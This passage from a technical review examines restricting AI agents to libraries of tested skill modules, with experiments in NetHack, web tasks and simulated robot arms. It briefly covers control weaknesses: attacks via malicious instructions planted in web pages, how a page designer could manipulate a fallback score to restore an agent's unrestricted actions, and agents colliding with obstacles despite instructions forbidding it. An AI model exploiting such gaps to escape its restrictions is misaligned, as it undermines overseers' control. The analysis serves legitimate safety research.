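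The guarantees for admitted modules can also hold in new tasks. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, rearranged trained modules to solve other labyrinths. In one case, before the agent had taken a step in the new labyrinth, the software correctly predicted that the new combination would meet its target.

The promise is hard to check because it must hold from every permitted start state. Neary and colleagues estimated each p from 300 runs with random start states, which measures the average and could miss a bad one. They acknowledge that this gives only a rough estimate of the minimum. An engineer can improve the estimate by testing each module from the states where the preceding modules actually stop, and by searching for the worst start states.

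The guarantee can also fail completely if the description of the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose pick-up-the-cup and open-the-door each succeed 99% of the time, so the robot should manage both at least 98% of the time. The engineer tested open-the-door with an empty gripper, but her description records only where the robot is and whether the door is closed, not what the gripper is holding. Under this description, open-the-door may start from the state in which pick-up-the-cup ends. If the robot can open doors only 20% of the time while holding a cup, the pair will succeed about 20% of the time.

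Once the description includes the gripper's contents, the engineer can make an empty gripper a precondition. The software will then detect that the two modules don't join, so the robot needs to put down the cup first or learn to open doors while holding one. Neary and colleagues took a similar precaution in a version of the labyrinth with a rolling ball. Their start and end states limit the ball's speed as well as its position, because a module that learned to steer a slow ball might send a fast one into the lava.

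A robot can also be wrong about whether a module has finished. The 2023 paper covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, but assumes that something reliably detects when a module has reached an end state. A robot that mistakes a door that is ajar for an open one will start the next module from a state in which nobody tested that module.

Qin and colleagues' experiments show how much the handover between modules matters. Their robot had to fit a peg into a hole with two arms, and it switched among four modules on a fixed timer, whether or not the current one had finished. Of the runs in which the robot got the peg into position, only 2.3% ended with the peg still there. With a single module given the same total training, the figure was 73.4%. When Qin and colleagues restored a proper termination condition in place of the timer, the robot kept the peg in position more often in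 every training run.

Even where the chain holds, the guarantee covers only the failures the engineer defined. In the labyrinth, touching lava ends the run, so a successful run has avoided the lava, but up to 5% of runs may still end in it. A successful run can also cause harm that nobody listed, including harm that arises only when modules that are harmless on their own are combined.

### New versions and rollback

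A robot that stays in service for years will need new versions of its modules, for example when it gets a different gripper. A retrained network has no readable record of what changed, so an engineer has to compare how the old and new versions behave. Qin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the peg task. In each of four training runs, they spoiled three updates by adding random noise to the modules' parameters.

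The first method was a gate that ran the old and new versions of a module 30 times each and accepted the new one only if its average reward was at most 10% lower. Qin and colleagues spoiled 12 updates by adding enough noise to reduce each one's reward by at least 16%. The gate blocked all 12, but this was a fairly easy test because every drop exceeded the 10% limit. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the updates they had not spoiled. Some of these may have been worse than the old versions too, since ordinary training can also degrade a module.

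The other method, rollback, accepted every update and restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of the 12 spoiled updates and never reversed an unspoiled one. All three misses came from the same training run, where the drops were between 6 and 13.4%. Rollback also acts only after the robot has used the bad version, and restoring the old module doesn't repair physical damage such as a broken handle. It is therefore useful as a backup to a gate but can't replace one.

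A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can let performance decline over several updates. If five updates in a row each lose 10%, all of them pass, but the robot ends up with 59% of its original reward. Bai and colleagues prevent this by requiring that a skill be no worse on the practice layouts than any previously accepted version.

Qin and colleagues' two methods measure only reward, not safety. Even if they measured safety, thirty runs would be too few, because a module with an unsafe event in 1% of runs would have a 74% chance of completing all thirty without one. A new version of a module therefore needs the full admission test as well as a comparison with the old version.

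The engineer also has to check the modules that come before and after the one she has changed. A new version of go-to-the-door might stop closer to the door but leave the robot somewhere open-the-door can't start. Going back to an old version of one module can cause the same problem if other modules have changed since. It is safer to store sets of versions that passed their tests together, and to restore a complete set when something goes wrong.

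## Measuring performance on new tasks

Admission tests measure how well each module does its own job, but not whether the library suits tasks its builders didn't anticipate. Testing that requires running the whole agent on new tasks and comparing it with an agent that differs only in what its controller may call.

### A fair comparison

To measure what the skill modules contribute, an experimenter has to change only the list of available actions and keep the model, the tasks, the observations and the surrounding software the same. Suppose a robot restricted to skill modules fetches 80% of the cups it is sent for, while a robot in another laboratory, using only primitive actions and a different language model, fetches 30%. The gap could come from the models, the cups or the kitchens rather than the modules.

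She also needs to test the agent under skill-only, primitive-only and mixed control. Comparing skill-only with primitive-only control shows how much the skill library helps. Comparing skill-only with mixed control, using the same library, shows how much performance the agent loses without primitive actions. The second comparison matters more to someone who wants a restricted agent.

It is hard to compare agents at equal effort because one module call may cover hundreds of steps. Two agents that make the same number of decisions can therefore see very different amounts of the environment. An experimenter can usually hold only one of decisions, steps or money equal, and should report which.

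### CodeHack

Cupiał and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026 with CodeHack, their library of 78 NetHack modules. They tested 14 language models without extra training. Each model played 64 games under each kind of control, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of its cost. All three kinds of control used the same software, text observations and prompt, apart from the list of actions and their descriptions. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so the agents could not have memorised the levels.

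| Average over 14 models | Primitive-only | Skill-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Game score | 84 | 318 | 291 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Tokens per game | 6.72 million | 1.74 million | 3.54 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

All 14 models progressed further with skill-only than with primitive-only control, so the advantage doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

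Skill-only and mixed control are much harder to tell apart by performance. Mixed control led to more progression for six models and less for the other eight. Gemma3-12B, a fairly small model, fell from 0.89% to 0.13% when its primitive actions were restored, while Qwen-3.5-27B rose from 3.41% to 3.65%. On average, removing the primitives did not lower these agents' progression. The value loss could still be above zero, because it compares the best achievable scores, and none of these agents came close to playing well.

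GPT-5 accounts for most of the cost, at $50.41 per game with primitives and $6.44 with skills. Without it, the averages would be about $0.80 and $0.14, still a saving of 83%. The saving comes mainly from calling the language model about a fifth as often. A few models used more tokens with skills. Gemma3-12B's use rose from about 138,000 tokens per game to 781,000, probably because its primitive-only games got stuck immediately and the software ends a game after 150 steps without progress.

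The gap between primitives and skills is only partly due to the length of the modules. People who know NetHack wrote the modules, then fixed failures they saw in test games played by humans and by GPT-5. The modules also spare the model a clumsy interface, in which throwing a javelin takes separate keys for the command, the item and the direction. The experiment therefore measures the value of good modules with expert knowledge built in. A library that an agent extracted from its own runs might help much less.

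### What a progression of 2% means

The progression figure comes from *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models. Its developers took records of human NetHack games and calculated how often players who reached a given dungeon level went on to win. They did the same for experience levels, which rise as a character defeats monsters. An agent's progression is the higher of the two chances, based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reached:

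progression = max(chance of winning from that dungeon level, chance of winning from that experience level)

The start of the game counts as 0% and victory as 100%. Epoch AI's summary of the test, *BALROG*, lists ranges of 1 to 50 for dungeon levels and 1 to 30 for experience levels.

An average of 1.98% therefore means that the agents typically reached points from which about one human player in 50 goes on to win, not that they completed 2% of the game. Human players rarely win either. According to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), about 0.96% of the games on a public server in January 2024 ended in victory.

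The metric may overrate an agent that hurries downstairs. A human player who reaches the fifth level has often spent time getting stronger first, but a weak character that runs there gets the same score. CodeHack includes a module for going down stairs, the behaviour that this metric rewards.

Even with that help, no agent came close to winning, which requires descending more than 50 levels, retrieving an amulet and climbing back to the surface. The best untrained agent, GPT-5 with skills, had a progression of 4.64% and reached level 5.73 on average. It reached the fourth level in 84% of its games, compared with 3% under primitive-only control, but the eighth in only 25%. Its average score was 1,279. The winning agent in a 2021 public competition had a median score of 5,300, which *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) describes as only just above a beginner's. The rules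 differed, so this comparison is rough.

### Training under each kind of control

Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, using the increase in game score as the reward. They report that skill-only agents gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels from training as primitive-only agents, and that mixed agents gained 8.6 times as many.

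Those ratios depend heavily on the choice of measure. The same runs can be compared by progression:

| Progression | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, primitive-only | 0.12% | 1.54% |
| Llama, skill-only | 1.59% | 3.45% |
| Llama, mixed | 0.90% | 3.37% |
| Qwen, primitive-only | 0.29% | 1.94% |
| Qwen, skill-only | 1.49% | 4.36% |
| Qwen, mixed | 0.94% | 3.64% |

By this measure, the skill-only agents gained only about 1.5 times as much as the primitive-only agents, and the mixed agents gained about 1.7 times as much. On the game score, which training rewarded, the skill-only agents gained 1.7 times as much as the primitive-only agents. The primitive-only agents still ended at an average depth of about 1.5 levels, so they presumably improved by fighting near the surface. The skill-only agents finished well ahead on every measure, but the "7.2 times" figure comes from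 the measure that favors them most.

Each training update used the same number of decisions, so the agents with modules saw more of the game per update. This probably explains some of their advantage. The three kinds of control ranked in the same order when the researchers plotted the results against hours of training instead.

The study's highest progression, 5.25%, came from a skill-only Qwen agent trained first by imitating a larger model's games and then by reinforcement learning.

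### Removing modules

Cupiał and colleagues tested the library's coverage by deleting modules, since coverage is hard to judge from a list of names. They divided the library into five families and removed one family at a time, then ran the model Gemma-4-31B for 64 games under skill-only control and 64 under mixed control.

The family for exploration, navigation and search has 16 modules, including those for climbing and descending stairs. Without it, the skill-only agent could hardly explore or get deeper into the dungeon. The mixed agent could still use primitive actions to walk to the stairs one step at a time, and its performance generally fell less than the skill-only agent's when a family was removed. But its performance also fell most when this family was removed, so having the primitive actions didn't mean it could use them well.

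This test covered one model and removed large groups of modules. A real library is more likely to lack only one or two, and the effect would then depend on whether a task needs the missing behaviour.

An agent may also fail to notice that a new task needs a skill it lacks. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) reports a related problem in robot models trained on data with every movement labelled by type. The paper calls these types "primitives", though they are closer to skill modules. The labels helped when a new task combined familiar types. When the task needed an unfamiliar type, the models appeared to treat what people had just demonstrated as the nearest type they knew, and did worse than models trained without labels. Similarly, a household robot that only knows how to push and pull might pull a sliding door off its rail.

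### The vault

A single missing module can prevent an agent from taking an action it needs. In one NetHack game, a vault guard told GPT-5 to drop its gold, but the library has no module for dropping gold. It has seven for dropping other things, including cursed items, spare weapons and unidentified potions.

At first the agent made no progress, opening and cancelling menus unrelated to the problem and stepping north and back south. At its 480th decision it called the module "explore", which ended without taking a step. By the 483rd decision, the guard was repeating his demand. The agent, which was under mixed control, then used two primitive commands to get rid of the gold and two more to move east along the exit corridor. At decision 488 it called "explore" again, and this time the module worked.

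A skill-only agent in that room could have kept calling "explore" indefinitely. Nobody ran such an agent from the same position, but none of its 78 modules would have let it do what the guard asked.

In a different game, a library module failed in a situation that its name suggested it would cover. GPT-5 called "fight_ranged", the module for attacking from a distance, and it returned a message that there was no ranged weapon or ammunition, although the agent was carrying a javelin. The agent threw the javelin with three primitive commands, killed the monster, walked over to the dropped weapons and called a module to pick them up.

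Cupiał and colleagues selected these two cases as illustrations and don't know how often such recoveries happen. They also saw GPT-5 switch to primitives too late or use them aimlessly.

### Moving to other tasks

MiniHack is a set of smaller tasks built from NetHack's rules, such as finding the stairs in a maze of corridors. Across seven of these tasks, GPT-5's average success rate without training was 55 percentage points higher with skills than with primitives. On the hardest task, which includes a maze, a river of lava and a minotaur, it succeeded 25% of the time with skills and never with primitives.

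These results are weaker evidence of performance on new tasks than they seem, because the researchers tailored the modules to the MiniHack tasks. They chose a subset of the library to suit each task and wrote seven extra modules for crossing lava and levitating, including one called "cross_lava_river".

A second experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B only on NetHack and then tested it on the MiniHack tasks to see whether the controller's training carried over. The model's average success rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8% with skills and from 12.2% to 24.8% with primitives. The primitive-only agent gained more but still performed far worse overall. Most of its extra gain came on the corridor tasks, where the skill-only agent had less room to improve.

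One skill-only result got worse, on a task where the agent has to find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur that blocks the way. Training on NetHack may have made the controller favor everyday modules such as exploring and hand-to-hand fighting, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The hardest task remained unsolved. The experiment included no mixed agents, so it can't show how much the restriction itself hurt performance on the new tasks.

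### A library of 78 modules is not small

CodeHack's skill-only controller replaces NetHack's 93 basic commands with a list of skills almost as long, and a reviewer would have 78 procedures to check. Four of the controller's modules ("yes", "no", "cancel" and "more") only respond to prompts.

The trained controllers used only a few skill modules often. After reinforcement learning, "explore" was by far the most frequent call in the skill-only games, and fighting, opening doors, using stairs and searching for hidden doors made up much of the rest. No one tested an agent confined to those modules, so it is unknown whether a library of five or ten would be enough. Call frequency is also a poor guide to how much an agent needs a module, since CodeHack's "emergency_escape" may run once in a game and save the character's life.

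*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a much shorter list, with five NetHack modules trained to explore, go down, go up, deal with shopkeepers and use altars. People described each module in words, and a language model turned the descriptions into rewards for training and code that determined when each module could start and stop. For every new task, the language model wrote a short program that selected which module to call. The modules received no further training.

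This agent found the entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of its games and reached the level called Delphi in 29%. The rates were 0.1% and 0% for a language model choosing primitive actions, and 3.2% and 0% for agents trained by reinforcement learning on each task separately, with the task's own reward. The agent could also combine the five modules to follow longer instructions. One such instruction was to move between the first three levels, collect 20 pieces of gold, defeat 25 monsters and then quit the game, and the agent succeeded 24.8% of the time.

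The agent has only five modules, but they are very broad. The exploring module has to collect items and survive any encounter, and the network behind it chooses among the game's low-level actions. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues chose both the modules and the tasks, and they acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible with any combination of the modules. They didn't test an agent that could choose low-level actions directly as well as modules, so it is also unknown here how much leaving those actions out hurts performance.

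Neither study measured safety, so the results of both concern performance alone.

### ASI on unfamiliar websites

NetHack's rules never change, but an office agent may have to use a website that nobody considered when its modules were written. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with ASI, the system that extracts short programs from successful runs and checks them by replay.

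The first test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, and completed 40.4% of the tasks, compared with 32.7% for the same model without a library. The difference is 7.7 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 23.5%, which is the figure the paper reports. AWM, a similar system that stores its lessons as text, completed 36.3%.

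The researchers then tested the libraries from the copies on real websites of the same kind, with ten requests for each pair of sites. All the requests were for information, such as the price range of beauty products, because a mistaken purchase or password change would have had real consequences.

| From the copy to the real site | No library | AWM (text) | ASI (programs) | ASI, with changes to the library allowed |
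|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopMarket to Target | 80.0%, 5.4 steps | 80.0%, 5.0 steps | 90.0%, 3.4 steps | 90.0%, 3.2 steps |
| Postmill to Reddit | 40.0%, 4.8 steps | 56.7%, 4.8 steps | 76.7%, 4.4 steps | 76.7%, 4.0 steps |
| OpenStreetMap to Google Maps | 63.3%, 7.4 steps | 100.0%, 6.2 steps | 93.3%, 4.4 steps | 93.3%, 4.2 steps |

ASI succeeded significantly more often than the agent without a library. It also succeeded more often than AWM, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). ASI needed significantly fewer steps than AWM. These estimates are rough because each site had only ten requests.

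Only some of the modules worked on the new sites. The product search module transferred from OneStopMarket to Target. The sorting module did not, because it picks an option from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agents usually noticed this and seldom tried to use the outdated module.

ASI adds its skill modules to a standard list of 15 primitive actions, which includes clicking, typing and going to any web address. When the sorting module failed, the agent could click on the sidebar instead. An agent restricted to the same modules would have had no way to sort the products, so ASI's results can't be used to predict how well a restricted agent would do on a new site.

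Most of the improvement seems to have come from better lessons rather than from being able to call the modules. On WebArena's shopping site, an agent given unchecked lessons as text completed 32.6% of the tasks. An agent given the checked programs rewritten as text, which it could read but not run, completed 39.0%. Letting the agent call the programs raised this only to 40.1%.

Other studies of language-model agents suggest that modules transfer poorly to new tasks. In *Beyond Domains*, He, Cui and colleagues (2026) retested ASI and two similar systems on 60 web tasks. The agents used their modules much less on new sites of the same kind, and even less on different kinds of site. The researchers were introducing a competing system, but the pattern appeared in all three older ones. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared kinds of skill across eleven models and three sets of tasks. It found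 that skills for part of a task could help on other tasks, while skills for a whole task hurt performance. Written advice also transferred better than code. This is a problem for a designer who wants a restricted agent, because advice doesn't limit what the agent can do.

Counting the tasks in which an agent uses a module can hide how much it relies on primitive actions. When Wang and colleagues tested WEBXSKILL with GPT-5, the agent called at least one module in 70.8% of tasks, but only 16.5% of its steps were module calls. Restricting that agent to modules would mean replacing the other 83.5% of its steps.

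### When no module fits

Someone will eventually ask the household robot to turn off a dripping tap, and it will have no module for taps. The controller or its software must first recognise that the module is missing. CodeHack helps by notifying the controller when a module ends without taking a step, although GPT-5 still needed several attempts in the vault. The robot can then refuse, ask a person, fall back on its primitive actions or wait for a new module, and each choice affects the restriction differently.

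A robot that refuses to fix a dripping tap because its modules don't allow the repair stays within its restriction. ASI's standard list includes a command that reports a request as infeasible. An experimenter should count refusals separately from other failures. If she records only successes, a robot that stops and reports the problem gets the same score as one that breaks the tap.

Asking a person also preserves the restriction, as long as she turns off the tap herself or points to a module the controller overlooked. If she can approve individual motor commands, the restriction is only as reliable as her judgement, and she may be much less careful with the fiftieth request of the day than with the first.

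Falling back on primitives is the most convenient response, but it gives up skill-only control. Permitting it only when no module fits is a weak safeguard, because it depends on how the system decides that nothing fits. He and colleagues' system scores how well each stored module matches the current subtask and web page. If the best score is below a threshold, the language model reverts to choosing primitive actions. This is sensible for performance, since running a poorly matched module could ruin the task. But whoever designs a web page can influence the score, so a page with a sufficiently odd layout could restore the agent's access to primitives.

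A designer can make the fallback much narrower. In the vault, the agent needed to drop gold and walk a few steps, so permission to use one command with one argument would have solved most of the problem. That permission is a small new module, and an engineer can test it like any other.

Adding a module changes the list that people tested, although the controller is still restricted to a list. The new module and the combinations it makes possible need their own admission tests, and a person, rather than the agent, must decide whether to admit the module. Adding modules may not raise the success rate of an agent that can still use primitive actions. When ASI could revise its library on the new websites, it saved a few steps but its success rate stayed the same. A skill-only agent might gain far more, because a new module may be its only way to do the task.

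If a robot has to stay restricted, it makes sense for it to refuse or ask when it lacks a suitable module, and for an engineer to add the module later. For example, if the robot has no module for turning off a tap, the owner turns it off and the robot records the gap. An engineer who later finds 40 such records about taps and one about a piano can build the tap module first.

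## Measuring performance when conditions change

An agent can also fail at a familiar task because something around it has changed. For example, the household robot may fail to fetch a cup after someone has moved the table. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a module and those in which an agent uses it. We can learn little about distribution shift from Cupiał and colleagues' MiniHack results, because those tasks follow NetHack's rules.

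Shift can cause three kinds of failure, and each needs its own measurement:

| Failure | Example | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The module no longer works | The owner replaces a round doorknob with a lever, and open-the-door can't turn it | Run the module alone before and after the change, and compare its success rates |
| The module works but causes harm nobody tested for | Pick-up-the-cup lifts the cup but sweeps a vase off the counter | Count the successful runs that did harm |
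| The controller picks the wrong module | The robot has one module for lifting mugs and another for wine glasses, and uses the mug module on a new glass | Restart failed runs from the same state with the other modules, and count how often one succeeds |

The agent's overall success rate doesn't show whether a module broke or the controller chose badly, because it falls in both cases. It may not fall at all when a module does harm.

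### When a module stops working

A policy that always succeeds under familiar conditions may often fail when conditions change. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. With 20 demonstrations per task, an ordinary policy succeeded in 100% of tests where the objects were within the demonstrated range, but in 46.7% of tests where they were outside that range or in new combinations of familiar positions. This policy would have passed an admission test that used only the familiar layouts.

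The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra redesign the policies. For the drawer, one design expressed the hand's movements relative to the handle, so that moving the cabinet mattered less. With two demonstrations per task, the redesigned policies succeeded in 89.6% of the shifted tests, compared with 29.0% for ordinary ones. But the final designs benefited from feedback on layouts with the same kinds of shift, so the 89.6% applies to shifts that somebody had anticipated. Astra's first designs, made without that feedback, succeeded in 56.0% of the tests.

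*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) measured the same kind of failure in agents that use websites. Changes to what the agent perceives lowered the average success rate from 41.0% to 35.2%, and changes to which actions work lowered it to 18.7%. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.8% to 16.7% with the first kind of change and to 27.6% with the second. One of the agents, ASI, uses mixed control, so a skill-only agent might have done worse.

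*DRIVE* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons that modules fail: the page layout changes, the label a module uses to find a button no longer matches, or a pop-up covers the button. DRIVE's software tries to repair such modules and removes any that keep failing. This works best when the failure is visible, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that a skill can go out of date without producing any error. Suppose an invoice form changes to require the price before tax. The module file-the-invoice will still enter the price after tax and submit the form, so a test has to check the amount on the filed invoice.

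A robot's own actions can also create unfamiliar conditions. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested household modules in simulation. From clean starting states taken from demonstrations, the pick-up module succeeded 28 times out of 29, and the door-opening module succeeded all seven times. But when the same modules ran one after another, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in its tasks. Each module began wherever the last one had left the gripper, the objects and the cameras, and its training had included few such states. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that clean-start scores poorly predict how a chain of modules will perform.

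### When a module works and does harm

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that modules can complete a task while causing new harm. It tested agents on 32 simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to move objects without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle or a mug. In half of the tasks the obstacle stood beside the target object, and in the other half it stood in the path along which the arm would naturally carry that object. Each agent had ten runs per task, or 320 in total. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. The agent's instructions forbade touching the obstacle.

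The simplest agent was a language model that controlled the robot arm directly. Xu and colleagues then added a frozen robot policy and skills stored from earlier tasks. With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, these additions raised task success from 34.4% to 50.0%, but collision avoidance fell from 62.5% to 34.4%. Safe success, which requires completing the task without a collision, fell from 30.9% to 18.8%.

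Subtracting these rates from one another shows where the extra collisions occurred:

| Outcome with GPT-6 Astra | Language model alone | With skills and robot policy | With safety checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 30.9% | 18.8% | 78.1% |
| Task completed, collision | 3.5% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Task failed, no collision | 31.6% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| Task failed, collision | 34.0% | 34.4% | 5.0% |

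Almost all the additional collisions happened in runs that completed the task. The obstacle moved in about one in ten successful runs without the skills and the robot policy, and in more than six in ten with them. An experimenter who recorded only task success would have reported an improvement.

Xu and colleagues point out that when the obstacle stood in the path, some of the simpler agent's runs failed before the arm reached it. Some of the agent's avoidance was therefore incompetence. But incompetence can't explain the fall in safe success, since only runs that complete the task count towards it.

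GPT-5.5 had more mixed results. Its safe success rate rose from 22.2% to 31.3% overall, and the only drop was from 25.6% to 13.1% when the obstacle stood beside the target. But the share of its successful runs that included a collision rose from 29% to 44%.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the robot having learned its skills in scenes without obstacles. When a stored skill matches the task, the robot replays it without adapting it to the obstacle. The skills rarely cover carrying an object across the table, so the robot plans that movement from scratch, and it takes the obstacle into account mainly during this planning.

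This explanation fits GPT-5.5 well, because its safe success fell only near the target, where it used the skills most. It fits Astra less well, because when the obstacle stood in the path, Astra's collision avoidance also fell, from 74.4% to 49.4%, and its safe success fell from 31.3% to 25.6%. The comparison also added the skills and the robot policy at the same time, so either could be responsible. π0.5, a robot policy tested without a language model, avoided the obstacle in only 17.1% of runs. A more direct test would be to acquire the same skills again in scenes with obstacles and repeat the comparison.

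The safety checks worked much better than the instruction. Before the arm moves, software outside the language model rejects any route that brings the gripper or the object it holds within 12 cm of the obstacle, or passes less than 5 cm above it. If the obstacle is next to the target, another component chooses a grasp from the side farthest from the obstacle. With both checks, Astra completed 81.2% of runs and avoided collisions in 91.9%. With the route check alone, the figures were 74.4% and 80.0%. On a physical arm, in 40 trials with GPT-5.5, both checks together raised collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5% and success from 27.5% to 65.0%.

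Each of these agents could plan its own movements beyond its stored skills, so the experiment tests the effect of having skills, not of being restricted to them. A robot restricted to the same library couldn't have planned a new route around the bottle, but it also couldn't have improvised a dangerous one. Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether the lost flexibility or the avoided danger would matter more. They do show that a skill can be hazardous in a scene its makers never tried, and restricting the controller to such skills wouldn't remove that hazard.

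### When the controller picks the wrong module

Jiang and colleagues' second experiment, which uses skill-only control, comes closer to testing a restricted agent. Its controller, a language model, can only choose a frozen policy, fill in arguments such as which object to lift, and set a time limit and stopping conditions. It can't write control code or change the library.

Before the controller starts, a separate agent running on the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, builds the library from 12 demonstrations of each task. It divides the demonstrations into skills and trains several policies for each skill. Each of these policies is based on a different *structural prior*, an assumption about what the movement depends on. One grasping policy might be based on the assumption that only the gripper's position relative to the object matters, in which case it should still work after the object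 has moved. For each policy, the library stores a description of its assumption, the conditions in which the policy should start and end, the range of its training data and its test results.

The tests used five simulated tasks, such as swapping two blocks or pouring particles into a bowl:

| Agent | Objects outside the demonstrated range | Changed starting point or goal | New combinations of skills |
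|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on the whole task | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Controller with the full library | 50.0% | 92.5% | 8 of 16 |
| Same policies, with descriptions and test results hidden | 20.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 16 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the controller's choices, because both agents had the same policies. Hiding the information lowered the success rate on shifted objects by 30 percentage points. Many of the additional failures must therefore have come from choosing or using the policies badly. A builder who saw only the 20.0% might have retrained policies that were already good enough.

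The 50.0% figure calls for some caution. The objects stood only 13 to 27.5 mm from their usual positions, and the demonstrations had varied those positions by 8 to 15 mm. Jiang and colleagues first tried a harder version and, after seeing the results, halved the distance by which objects fell outside the demonstrated range. Each agent also had only 40 runs with shifted objects.

Information about the modules can also mislead the controller. Jiang and colleagues tested each policy from the starting states in the demonstrations and gave the controller the scores. In one task, the robot must take a peg out of a covered box and insert it in a hole. An agent without the scores succeeded in all eight layouts with a shifted peg, while the agent with the scores succeeded in one.

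One policy for turning the peg scored 0 out of 12 because the test checked the result only at the end, at step 570. In every run, the policy reached the required position between steps 347 and 384 and then drifted away. In actual use, the controller could have stopped it as soon as the peg was in position. But the verification report advised against using this policy and recommended another, which had scored 8 out of 12, and the controller started with that one every time.

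On the other four tasks combined, the agent with scores succeeded 19 times out of 32, against 13 for the agent without them. The agent with scores also had an extra policy for each skill, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. Test scores are still worth giving to a controller, but they should be measured in the states where the controller will call the module, with the same stopping rule.

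A small library may make it easier to choose the right module. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, agents can get worse at finding the right skill as a library grows, often once it holds tens to hundreds of entries. But some failures in Jiang and colleagues' experiment came from a missing module rather than a poor choice. When the robot dropped an object, it had no module for going back to pick it up, because none of the demonstrations included a mistake. Restarting such a run with each of the other modules would show that none of them works and that the library needs a new one.

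The experiment measured success but not harm. An agent without test scores got credit for putting a block in a drawer even though the block was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second.

### Preconditions as a defence

A precondition can guard against all three failures if it detects the change before the module starts. Jiang and colleagues describe what it has to achieve in terms of two sets of states:

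- W is the set of states from which the module succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.
- A is the set of states in which the stated conditions allow the call.

Every state in A should be in W, or the agent will call the module where it fails. A should cover as much of W as possible, or the agent will refuse calls that would have worked. For safety, W should include only states from which the module also avoids harm.

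Shift is difficult because it can shrink W while leaving A unchanged. For example, the precondition of open-the-door may require a closed, unlocked door within reach. If a toddler is sitting behind the door, the precondition still holds, and the robot opens the door into the child. The skills in Xu and colleagues' experiment had a similar gap. They worked safely only when nothing stood near the target, but the agent could use them even when something did.

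Stricter conditions for moving on to the next module can help. Rui and colleagues kept the tasks and modules the same but changed the check that follows the robot's navigation module, so that the next object had to be within arm's reach instead of just in the same area. The new check detected 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for its next module, and the robot made 25 more attempts to move into position. It completed the steps for turning on a radio, which it had failed to do before. Most of the other failures remained because the robot had no module that could reach the right place, even when the check showed it was in the wrong one.

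Someone still has to think of the conditions, but Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, try to learn them for agents that operate computers. As the agent explores, a language model stores with each skill the steps that worked, lessons from failures, and *risk guards*, which are conditions based on safety violations the model detected. A guard might require the user's consent before the agent submits any data. When the agent later considers the skill, a language model judges whether the current situation meets the guards.

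Chen and colleagues report that SkillHarness reduces the rate of unsafe skills by 57.1% and improves safety in use by 31.9%. Both figures are easy to misread. To obtain the first, they checked each learned skill against the policies of a test called ST-WebAgentBench:

| System | Skills learned | Unsafe skills | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 16 | 12 | 75.0% |
| SkillWeaver | 39 | 17 | 43.6% |
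| SkillHarness | 46 | 1 | 2.2% |

The unsafe share averages 59.3% for the two older systems and is 57.1 percentage points lower for SkillHarness. That is a relative reduction of about 96%, so the published figure understates the difference. But the learning process used the same policies as the test, so the result covers only known risks.

The 31.9% also seems to be an average of percentage-point differences. Comparing SkillHarness with SkillWeaver and two versions of ASI on two tests gives six differences with a mean of about 31.9. Three are for tasks completed without breaking a policy, and three are for successful attacks using malicious instructions planted in web pages. The differences range from 8.3 to 75 points, so the average describes none of them well, and it doesn't mean that the agent committed 31.9% fewer violations.

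A more useful comparison removes one part of SkillHarness at a time. Without the learned conditions, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and task success fell from 79.8% to 76.2%. Removing the executable code, which a skill-only agent would depend on, changed neither number. The benefit in this test therefore came from written guidance that a language model reads.

How reliable that guidance is depends on the model using it. With the same system, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini but 31.8% against MAI-UI-8B, a small model. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the conditions can miss kinds of risk that were absent during learning.

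SkillHarness uses mixed control, so the language model can choose ordinary clicks and keystrokes when a skill's conditions aren't met. If code can check a condition, such as whether the gripper is empty, the dispatcher should enforce it so that the controller can't overlook it. A language model may have to judge vaguer conditions, such as whether the user has agreed, but designers should expect mistakes.

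### A test plan for changed conditions

Robotics researchers have seldom tested a fixed library in this way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) found no robot study, among those it reviewed, that changed the robot, the camera or the physics in a controlled way and reported what share of a stored code library still worked without adaptation. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

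1. Freeze the controller, the modules and the surrounding software, and measure them under the original conditions.
2. List what each module relies on, such as object positions, lighting, page layout or the absence of people. Choose the changes and their sizes before seeing any results.
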